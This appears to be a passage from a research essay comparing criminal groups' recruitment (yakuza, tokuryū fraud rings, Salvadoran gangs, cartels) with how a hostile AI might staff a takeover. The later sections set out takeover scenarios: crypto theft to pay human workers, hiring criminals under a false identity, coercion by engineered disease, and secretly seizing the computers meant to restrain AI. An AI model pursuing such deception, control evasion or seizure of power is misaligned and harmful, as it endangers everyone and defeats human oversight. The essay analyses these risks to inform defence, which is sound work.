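The 11 former yakuza members Hirosue interviewed most often said they left because of the birth of a child, fear of a prison term that would keep them from seeing the child, or the departure of a boss. They also said that the syndicates no longer enforced the traditional penalties for quitting. Italian mafias keep members partly by threatening them and their families, and the yakuza seem to have lost the ability to do this at the same time as they lost their income.

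There are signs that syndicates now struggle to recruit. In June 2026 Tokyo police arrested a member of the Matsuba-kai for allegedly assaulting and threatening a man he had met in prison to make him join, according to Tokyo Reporter's *Yakuza member accused of forcing former prison mate to join syndicate* (2026). One arrest is weak evidence, but a syndicate with enough willing applicants would not need to force anyone to join.

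### Groups without members

Of the 4,170 yakuza who formally left, police counted only 90 with a legitimate job, about 2%. Hoshino and Kamada think that many of the rest turned to fraud, along with current members who had lost their old income. They estimate that the ordinances account for nearly 40% of a rise in organized fraud in the early 2010s. Tokyo police arrested more yakuza members for fraud after the ordinance took effect, but arrests of members for other crimes did not increase.

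In the typical fraud, a caller phones an elderly person, poses as a grandson in trouble, and says he needs money at once. Leaders direct a few core members, who hire people for the exposed jobs. Callers phone the victims, receivers collect cash at the door, and withdrawers empty bank accounts at cash machines. Receivers and withdrawers are the easiest for police to catch, and they know the least about the operation.

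Japanese police call groups like these *tokuryū*, from the words for "anonymous" and "fluid". They form for a crime or a series of crimes, then break up. *As Japan's Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence* lists current and former yakuza, former motorcycle gang members and foreign gangsters among their organizers. The organizers recruit everyone else through social media and job sites, and Nagano Prefecture's *暴力団の現状と対策* describes these recruits as disposable.

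The advertisements are for what the Japanese press calls "dark part-time jobs". Many promise high pay for something harmless, such as collecting a parcel or driving a van. Recruiters then move the conversation to an encrypted app and ask for a photo of an identity card and details of the applicant's family. If the applicant learns that the job is a robbery and tries to back out, they threaten to come to his home. Since October 2024, police have publicly offered protection to applicants who come forward.

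*Japan Police Take Action against 12,000 People over "Tokuryu" in 2025* reports that police took action against 12,178 people over *tokuryū* crimes that year, about 2,000 more than in 2024. Of these, 4,759 had answered advertisements for dark part-time jobs. About 70% of the 12,178 were under 40, and 11% were teenagers. Another count puts *tokuryū* arrests in 2025 at 6,679, probably because it uses a narrower definition. The yakuza lost about 1,200 people that year, so police caught about four applicants for one-off criminal jobs for every person the syndicates lost. The number of applicants police missed is unknown.

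The police figures don't separate applicants who knew the work was criminal from those who didn't. Some must have guessed, since they were offered several hundred dollars just to collect an envelope. But unlike yakuza recruits, they could not have known which group they were working for.

The National Police Agency (2026) reports that phone fraud and similar schemes took ¥142 billion in 2025, five times as much as in 2020. Investment and romance scams on social media took another ¥183 billion, bringing the total to roughly $2 billion. Police arrested 2,338 people for phone fraud and similar schemes in 2025, fewer than in 2020, although the number of cases had doubled. Many of the callers may now work from abroad. Japanese police arrested 24 people over one operation based in Cambodia that impersonated police officers.

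Japan has responded mainly by looking for the organizers. The National Police Agency set up an analysis office of about 40 people, and Tokyo's police formed a special team of 100, which they doubled in April 2026. Police also sent 6,829 warnings in 2025 to people who had posted criminal job advertisements. *Japans Polizei erzielt Erfolge gegen Tokuryu-Gruppen trotz Problemen bei der Fahndung* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Tokyo team has had some success, but that the people behind the groups remain hard to reach. In 2025 police caught fewer than 70 leaders and masterminds of phone fraud. By late November 2026 prosecutors also planned to focus on identifying leaders (*Prosecutors to Focus on Identifying "Tokuryu" Crime Group Leaders*, 2026).

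Exclusion works badly against *tokuryū* groups because they have no members to exclude. A student who collects one envelope is more useful to them because he has a clean record and a bank account. The police also say that yakuza members bring *tokuryū* groups under their control, according to a longer version of the April report from Adnkronos (2026). The yakuza may therefore have replaced some members with strangers who don't appear in any membership count.

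### El Salvador's state of emergency

For decades two rival gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, controlled many poor neighborhoods in El Salvador and extorted money from shops, bus companies and households. By common estimates, they had 60,000 to 70,000 members before 2022, in a country of about six million. Over three days in late March 2022 the gangs killed 87 people. On March 27 the legislature declared a state of emergency at President Nayib Bukele's request, and it has renewed it every month since.

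El Salvador's state of emergency suspended the right to a lawyer and the right to hear the reason for an arrest, and it let police hold people for 15 days instead of three before bringing them to a judge. Within days the legislature also raised the sentence for belonging to a gang to between 20 and 30 years. Police and soldiers then went through the gangs' neighborhoods and arrested people because of tattoos, old police files, anonymous tips or where they lived. By the end of 2022 they had detained about 61,000 people.

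The total has since reached 93,000 detainees, almost 82,000 of whom have not had a trial, according to Zócalo's *Casi 82 mil detenidos en la "guerra" antipandillas de El Salvador*. The total equals about one in 65 Salvadorans.

The gangs lost control of the streets. In February 2023 El Faro, a Salvadoran news site highly critical of Bukele, reported after visits to their former strongholds that the gangs no longer existed as Salvadorans had known them. Official homicide counts fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024. These counts exclude people killed by the police and army, so the real numbers are somewhat higher, but the decline is still large.

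Homicides in El Salvador fell by more than 80% between 2015, when there were over 6,600, and 2021, so the emergency that began in March 2022 can't explain that fall. El Faro and the US Treasury say that Bukele's government secretly negotiated with gang leaders for fewer killings, which the government denies. After March 2022, the gangs could hardly operate. Nobody has counted recruits, but members who are in prison or in hiding are in no position to bring in new ones.

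El Salvador also imprisoned many innocent people. Bukele said in November 2024 that the authorities had released 8,000 innocent detainees. Amnesty International counts 470 deaths in custody and accuses the state of crimes against humanity (Mateos 2026, *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción*). It has also called for an independent investigation of torture and forced disappearances (Méndez 2026, *Amnistía Internacional pide investigar torturas, desapariciones y muertes bajo custodia*).

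*Régimen de excepción de Bukele* (Buitrago, 2026) reports that the Salvadoran legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario had counted more deaths, at least 554, by August 2026, and that the group says 94% of the dead had no ties to gangs. The group believes the true number of deaths may be above 1,000. Relatives of innocent people are probably more likely to approach such a group than relatives of gang members, so the 94% may not hold for all deaths, and it can't be applied to all detainees. But the state hasn't shown how many detainees were gang members either, since almost nine in ten are still untried.

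### Why mass arrests worked there

In the Mexican model, doubling arrests still leaves the cartels slightly larger after five years than at the start. In 2021 the cartels took in about 135 more people a week than they lost, and twice as many arrests would have removed only another 110 a week.

El Salvador was far beyond that point. From April to December 2022 police detained about 1,500 people a week. If the gangs recruited at the rate the Mexican model implies, 2.2 a week for every thousand members, their 65,000 members would have brought in about 143 recruits a week. Even if only one detainee in three belonged to a gang, police would have removed about 500 members a week, more than three times as many as the gangs would have recruited. In the model, a group also loses a larger share of its members each week as it shrinks.

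Few Salvadoran detainees have had the chance to leave prison and rejoin their gangs, whereas in the model of Mexican prison careers, cartel members rejoin after release. The prospect of 20 years in prison must also deter people from joining, and in 2022 a known gang member was more likely than not to be arrested within months.

MS-13 also could not have doubled wages to make up for the risk of arrest. In 2016 El Faro and The New York Times estimated the gang's income at $31.2 million a year, or $65 a month for each of its some 40,000 members. A Jalisco lookout earns $140 a week. MS-13's income came from extortion, which requires somebody to visit the same shops every week, and those collectors were the easiest members to find. Cartels earn much of their money from drug buyers abroad, who keep paying no matter which lookouts police arrest.

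The Salvadoran gangs had mostly handguns and did not fight the army. By contrast, when Mexican soldiers captured a son of Joaquín Guzmán in Culiacán in October 2019, gunmen took over parts of the city until the government let him go.

Mexico could physically copy El Salvador's mass detention, though it would be expensive and cruel. El Salvador detained about 1.4 people for every estimated gang member. The same ratio for 175,000 cartel members gives about 250,000 prisoners, roughly as many as Mexico's prisons hold now. Finding the members would be harder. They are spread over a country of 130 million, many do not live among their victims, and cartels pay some of the police who would have to arrest them.

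### Finding nearly all the members

| Group | Members | Share imprisoned or detained in a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican cartels, 2021 (model) | 175,000 | 3% | Growing |
| Yakuza, 2024 | 18,800 | 3% | Down 6% the next year |
| Salvadoran gangs, 2022 | 60,000–70,000 | about 30–90%, depending on how many detainees were members | Collapsed |

The Japanese and Salvadoran methods were very different, but both reached nearly every member. Japan didn't need to imprison members because banks and landlords could check customers against what police knew about the syndicates. El Salvador could round up members without evidence because many had tattoos and lived in neighborhoods where everybody knew them, but its information was worse than Japan's, so it had to arrest more people who had done nothing.

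Other policies reach fewer people. Italy's protected witnesses identified mafia members from the inside, but one case at a time, and Cosa Nostra is still recruiting. Job programs don't require the state to know who the members are, so most of the money goes to people who would never have joined. *Tokuryū* groups are the best protected, since the police don't know about a worker who takes part in one crime until he commits it, and his employers often don't know who he is afterward.

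Information about a criminal group is of little use to a state that does not want to act on it. In Jalisco, the authorities did nothing for about three years after someone reported the training camp at Teuchitlán. From the early 1990s, Japan had designated the main syndicates and knew where their offices were, yet membership barely changed for more than a decade. Membership fell quickly only after the prefectures made it an offense for other people to do business with the syndicates.

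## How far the evidence carries over to a hostile AI

Japan's yakuza and El Salvador's gangs ran short of workers because the state cut them off from a society that otherwise went on as before. A hostile AI might threaten society as a whole. No employer like it has ever existed, so we can only infer how people would respond to it from the behavior of criminal recruits or from economic models.

The evidence from criminal groups applies fairly well if people know only that the AI steals, seizes property and kills those who get in its way, which is roughly what Mexicans know about cartels. It applies poorly if they expect the AI to kill everyone. An AI that intended to do so but needed workers would have a strong reason to hide its intention.

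| Feature | Criminal employer | Hostile AI (inferred) | Recruiting is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it threatens | Rivals, outsiders, members who quit | Possibly everyone, including the recruit's family | harder |
| What savings will be worth | As much as anyone else's | Perhaps nothing if the AI wins | harder |
| Protection by officials | Common | Unlikely, unless a state sides with it | harder |
| Money for wages | Usually enough | Possibly far more | easier |
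| Where it can look for recruits | Mostly among neighbors, relatives and local job seekers | Anywhere with an internet connection | easier |
| Watching forced workers | Guards and walls | Cameras and phones as well | easier |

### What an AI could do as well as a cartel

Cartels find workers despite a reputation for murder, often while paying little more than legal jobs do, and criminal groups get other workers by tricking or capturing them. None of these methods requires a human employer.

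An AI might also have more money than a criminal organization. In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman points out that North Korea already funds itself partly by hacking and stealing cryptocurrency, and that a far more capable AI could do the same and hire people with the proceeds. At a Jalisco lookout's wage of about $7,300 a year, $10 billion would pay 1.4 million people for a year. Split among 30 million people, around the low end of Cotra's guess at how many an AI needs today, it would be $333 each. Shulman accepts that theft on this scale would not pay for a national army.

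The AI could also search more widely than a gang can. Suppose one adult in 100,000 would knowingly work for either. A gang in a city with a million adults would have ten candidates, while an AI hiring from the world's five billion people of working age would have 50,000. Finding them is the harder part, because anyone who refuses an approach may go to the police. The AI could reduce that risk by studying people before approaching them, as some scam recruiters reportedly do already.

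A hostile AI might not need to recruit anyone itself. Shulman suggests it could hire criminals under a false identity. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, imagines it posing as the yakuza and asking a government for servers because Amazon won't rent them any. Cartels and ransomware groups would then work for the AI as contractors, and their members would know as little about the client as a Japanese student who collects an envelope knows about the people behind the job.

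Forced labor depends on captives being easy to supervise. Shulman argues that an AI in control of a territory could monitor nearly everyone there through the cameras and microphones in their phones. That would make captives easier to hold than they were for the Lord's Resistance Army. But until an AI controls the territory, a worker it threatens can go to the police, and the AI needs people or robots to carry out the threat.

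### What criminals depend on and an AI might destroy

A cartel gunman has prospects that an employer intending to kill everyone could not offer him. He runs a high risk of being killed, but he will probably survive any given year. He can expect the cartel to leave his mother alone, and perhaps to protect her from its rivals. He spends his wages in shops that the cartel does not run, and his savings keep their value whether or not the cartel wins its war.

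The employer also depends on the wider economy. Cartels need foreign drug buyers, and roads, banks and phone networks that other people maintain. *The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, argues that an AI depends on chips, the factories that make them, those factories' suppliers, and ultimately a working economy and human cooperation. It concludes that neither AI nor humans can safely turn on the other.

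Until it takes over, a hostile AI depends on an economy that other people run, as cartels do, so the two differ less than they seem to. A power plant technician may hate the AI but stay at work because the plant also supplies hospitals and homes. The AI then keeps its electricity without hiring anyone. To deny the AI electricity while still supplying the others, he would have to cut off only its data centers, which a single technician can seldom do.

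A government could order businesses not to deal with a hostile AI, as Japan's prefectures did with the yakuza. A large data center has a known address, like a yakuza office, so electricity companies could refuse to serve it. Shulman describes large server farms as easy to identify and vulnerable early on. Smaller groups of chips are easier to scatter, and an AI with copies running on them in many places would be more like a *tokuryū* group, with no obvious target to cut off.

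Criminals also depend on officials who protect or ignore them, as the Jalisco cartel and Conti did. Governments that believed an AI threatened all of them would have little reason to tolerate it. Shulman argues that countries lagging behind in AI might still provide workers and land for server farms in exchange for advanced technology. Patel doubts that even China or Russia would be so foolish. Shulman replies that each government could fear that if it refused, another would accept.

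Ransomware offers some support for Shulman's view, since Russia tolerated hackers whose victims were mostly foreign. A state might shelter an AI on the same terms as long as it believed it was not a target itself.

### The participation condition when the employer threatens everyone

The earlier formula for when a person joins compared wages with the danger of the job. For a hostile AI, he also has to consider what happens to people who stay out. Let q be the chance that the AI wins. If it does, his family and he survive with chance x if he has worked for it and y if he has not. He values their survival at V dollars. If the AI loses, he keeps his wage premium, w − u, but other people punish him with chance p, at a cost of K. Let m be the amount that would overcome his conscience. Leaving out ordinary dangers, and assuming that he can use his wages only if the AI loses, he joins if

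(1 − q)(w − u − pK) + q(x − y)V > m

Nobody has estimated these terms, and the numbers below are only illustrations.

Suppose he believes that a victorious AI would kill everyone. Then x and y are both zero, and the second term disappears. At even odds of an AI victory, a wage premium of $30,000 is worth $15,000 to him, less the risk of punishment. If he is sure the AI will win, the premium is worth nothing. He can still spend money in the meantime, so an AI that paid by the week would do somewhat better than the formula implies. And if he is sure the AI will win, refusing won't save him either, so his choice depends only on his conscience.

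Suppose instead that the AI offers to protect those who help it, and he half believes it. He puts his family's chance of surviving an AI victory at 50% if he helps and 20% if he doesn't. Let V be $1 million, the wage premium $30,000, and the risk of punishment a 50% chance of something as bad as losing $200,000. If the AI loses, he ends up $70,000 worse off for having joined. With a 30% chance that the AI wins, the sum is

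0.7 × (−$70,000) + 0.3 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $41,000

so he joins unless his conscience would cost more than that to overcome. He would join without any wage premium if his price were below $20,000. At a 10% chance of an AI victory, the same sum is −$33,000 and he refuses even if he has no scruples. The balance tips at about 19%.

Shulman describes a harsher version, in which the AI releases a disease for which it has already made a remedy. People who surrender live while others die around them. In the formula, y falls towards zero and x stays high. A recruit may then accept the job without being bribed, greedy or mistaken.

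Each recruit makes an AI victory more likely, so whether joining is worthwhile depends on how many others join. If most people expect the AI to win, more will join and help it win, while few will join if most expect it to lose, which makes it likely to lose. In Acconcia and colleagues' model, informing on the mafia spreads in the same way. Governments could encourage people to refuse by showing that the AI can be stopped or by protecting those who refuse. Harsh punishment for collaborators would deter people from joining but give those who had already joined a reason to stay, as fear of going home did for the Lord's Resistance Army's captives.

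The formula also implies that self-interest does little to stop someone from helping. With the same numbers, a worker who raises the AI's chance of winning by one in a million loses 50 cents. Even a rare specialist who raises it by a percentage point loses about $5,000. The harm to everyone else affects his decision only through m, which may even be negative for someone who has grown attached to the AI or shares its aims.

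The closest thing to a survey is a series of informal Twitter polls from 2023, in which a blogger on AI asked whether a hostile superintelligence could carry out a simple plan to kill everyone. Respondents were, if anything, more confident that it could get people to do what it wanted than that it could get money. When asked about the whole plan, 34% favored the AI to succeed and 49% did not, and the most common objection was that it could not stop rival AIs. The respondents were people who chose to follow such discussions, and they were guessing what others would do. The blogger did not ask whether they would take the job themselves, or specify whether the workers would know who was paying them.

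### Whether anyone could believe the AI's promises

The offer of protection works only if the recruit believes x is higher than y. Criminal groups keep some promises because they expect to need people's trust again. Mafias support the families of imprisoned members, and victims would soon stop paying a ransomware group that never handed over decryption keys. Criminal groups are more likely to cheat when they are about to leave the business. BlackCat's operators reportedly kept an affiliate's $22 million ransom and shut down. An AI close to self-sufficiency would be in a similar position, because it would soon stop needing its entire workforce.

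Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the problem as bargaining. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to impose terms that suit it better. People who foresee this may prefer to halt the AI's progress while they can, even if both sides would gain from a lasting agreement. A device that binds the AI is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, also expects commitment problems between people and AI systems, and adds that each side could easily misjudge the other, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A recruit trying to estimate q would have the same difficulty.

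*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes the most detailed case for optimism. Thompson assumes an AI that is stronger than people, cares nothing for them and wants their resources, and asks when it would trade with them and when it would steal from them. The AI trades as long as a government is able and willing to punish theft. Without that protection, if there are rival AIs and people can move between them, each AI takes only part of what people produce, because taking everything would drive them away.

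If there is nowhere to go, the AI still has a reason for restraint. Suppose it can seize everything now, worth G, after which people produce little and it gets only R each year. Or it can tax them moderately and take T every year. It values next year's income at δ times this year's, where δ is below 1. Taxing is better if

δ ≥ (G − T) / (G − R)

With G at 100, T at 20 and R at 5, δ must be at least 0.84. A patient AI meets this threshold, and Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they can be backed up and have no natural lifespan. The AI then behaves like what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat". It might limit its own power to tax, since people who expect to keep more will produce more.

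This is a reason to expect people to survive, though on poor terms, because the AI in this version gives nothing in return for what it takes. Their survival also depends on human output remaining valuable. Suppose that robots could work the same mines once people were gone and bring in 30 a year. R is then larger than T, and the AI would need a δ of about 1.14 to spare people. Since δ cannot exceed 1, even a very patient AI would not spare them. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at everything would leave some work to them, because its computing power has better uses. Mohseni answers that people must add more than it takes to keep them. An AI that could achieve 95% of its output alone would give up at most 5% of its resources to keep them. If people needed 10% of those resources to live as well as before, no such bargain would be possible.

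*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations that rely on people to restore them. In the model, this dependence can favor AI systems that treat people well, but only if people reward good treatment and the AI cannot do without them. An AI population that is independent enough can keep growing as the human population shrinks.

Thompson's bleakest case is closer to a hired worker's situation. The AI has one chance to take what people have and no stake in their future. People therefore produce only what they need to live, so there is little to steal, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson bases this on research into how people in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits. Payment in advance removes much of the need for trust, because a technician paid every morning doesn't have to believe anything about next year, as long as the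 money still buys something. But it can't guarantee that his family will live after an AI victory, which was the most important part of the offer in the example above.

Withholding work also requires people to act together. Thompson treats humanity as one player, while a hostile AI would deal with individuals. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, they undercut each other until each receives only what it would get without a deal, however badly the AI needs the work. Lookouts already compete this way, which is partly why they earn so little.

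Workers whom the AI cannot replace could get much more. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on and stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else reaches the point of needing an AI that cares about people much sooner. The engineers with the most power to stop the AI may therefore get the most credible offers, since it would need them for years. An engineer who understood Mohseni's model would also see roughly when the offer would lapse.

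Some writers want to make AI promises enforceable by law. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi describes a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein to let AI systems own property and make contracts. They expect AIs to still want to hire people for work such as maintaining data centers. Assadi's own version doesn't depend on human labor, and people could live off what they own. A court might make an AI pay its workers as long as the AI needed courts. An AI already at war with governments has given up the use of their courts, so such laws matter more for whether an AI becomes openly hostile than for whether people would work for one that had.

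History suggests that people sometimes accept doubtful promises from a dangerous newcomer. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local groups who disliked its rulers, and that the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies afterwards. The allies wanted to defeat the Aztecs, whose rule they knew, and could only guess what Spanish rule would be like. An AI might find equally willing allies in a civil war or among rival states, particularly if it had not yet threatened them. Shulman says that the AI's promises of good treatment "might even be true", and that people facing immediate death might take the chance.

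### How many workers, and which ones

Criminal groups can already manage a few hundred hired workers. Conti had roughly 60 to 100 people on its payroll, and the Silent Ransom Group found strangers willing to walk into American law firms. Evidence from such groups gives little reason to expect that an AI would struggle to find people to rent servers, hold land, carry parcels or guard a building. Shulman argues that better weapons and targeting would reduce the number of allies an AI needed in a war.

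Openly staffing an economy is a different problem from staffing a cartel. Mexican cartels employ about three in 1,000 of the country's workers, mostly in jobs that need little training, and have never had to keep a power grid running. Whether recruits have the right skills matters even more than how many there are. A cartel can ignore the young men who turn it down because it can recruit others. But suppose a chip factory has 1,000 engineers trained on its machines and cannot run with fewer than 600. If half of them refuse to work, the factory stops, even if a million people without that training are willing to take their place.

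*The Silicon Leash* gives an idea of how many sites chip production depends on. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that uses the machines costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. A hostile AI would have to keep or replace enough skilled workers at many of these sites at once, and higher wages can't quickly produce more skilled workers. The LSD trade had a similar weakness when it ran short of chemists.

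Cotra and Lee disagree about how long such expertise will matter. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of this knowledge was never written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on it because that would be profitable, and the systems to learn the rest by trial and error. If Cotra is right, ordinary automation could remove engineers' power to stop an AI long before anyone asked them to refuse.

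Unskilled people directed through earpieces could then do much of the remaining work, and cartel recruitment shows that such people are easier to find than skilled workers. Lee thinks a society run this way would still need tens of millions of them, working in mines and forests and on telephone lines. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands once robots did most physical tasks. She would like someone to map the whole chain, work out how many people the AIs could lose without being affected, and track that number over time. Such a map would also show which workers could affect the AIs by refusing to work.

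A hostile AI could fill part of a shortage of skilled workers by forcing people to work. Scam compounds hold graduates, and a chip factory, like a compound, gathers its workers in one place. But compound bosses can check every day how much money each captive brings in, while a factory's managers can see that too many chips are faulty without knowing which of several hundred engineers caused it. An AI that understood the machines well enough to catch a saboteur might not need the engineers for much longer.

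How long a hostile AI could withstand a strike depends on the kind of work. A power plant needs people every day, so a walkout there could shut down data centers within days. AI Impacts puts the life of a chip at about five to seven years, so an AI that kept its electricity could survive a strike at every chip factory for several years, though it could not grow much in the meantime. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether that would be long enough for it to become self-sufficient.

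An AI that foresaw these difficulties would probably avoid hiring openly. In Shulman's main scenario, AI systems secretly take control of the computers that are supposed to restrain them, and people go on building chip factories and robots because everything seems to be going well. The workers earn normal wages from ordinary companies and have no reason to refuse. The AI no longer needs these workers by the time the robots stop taking orders.
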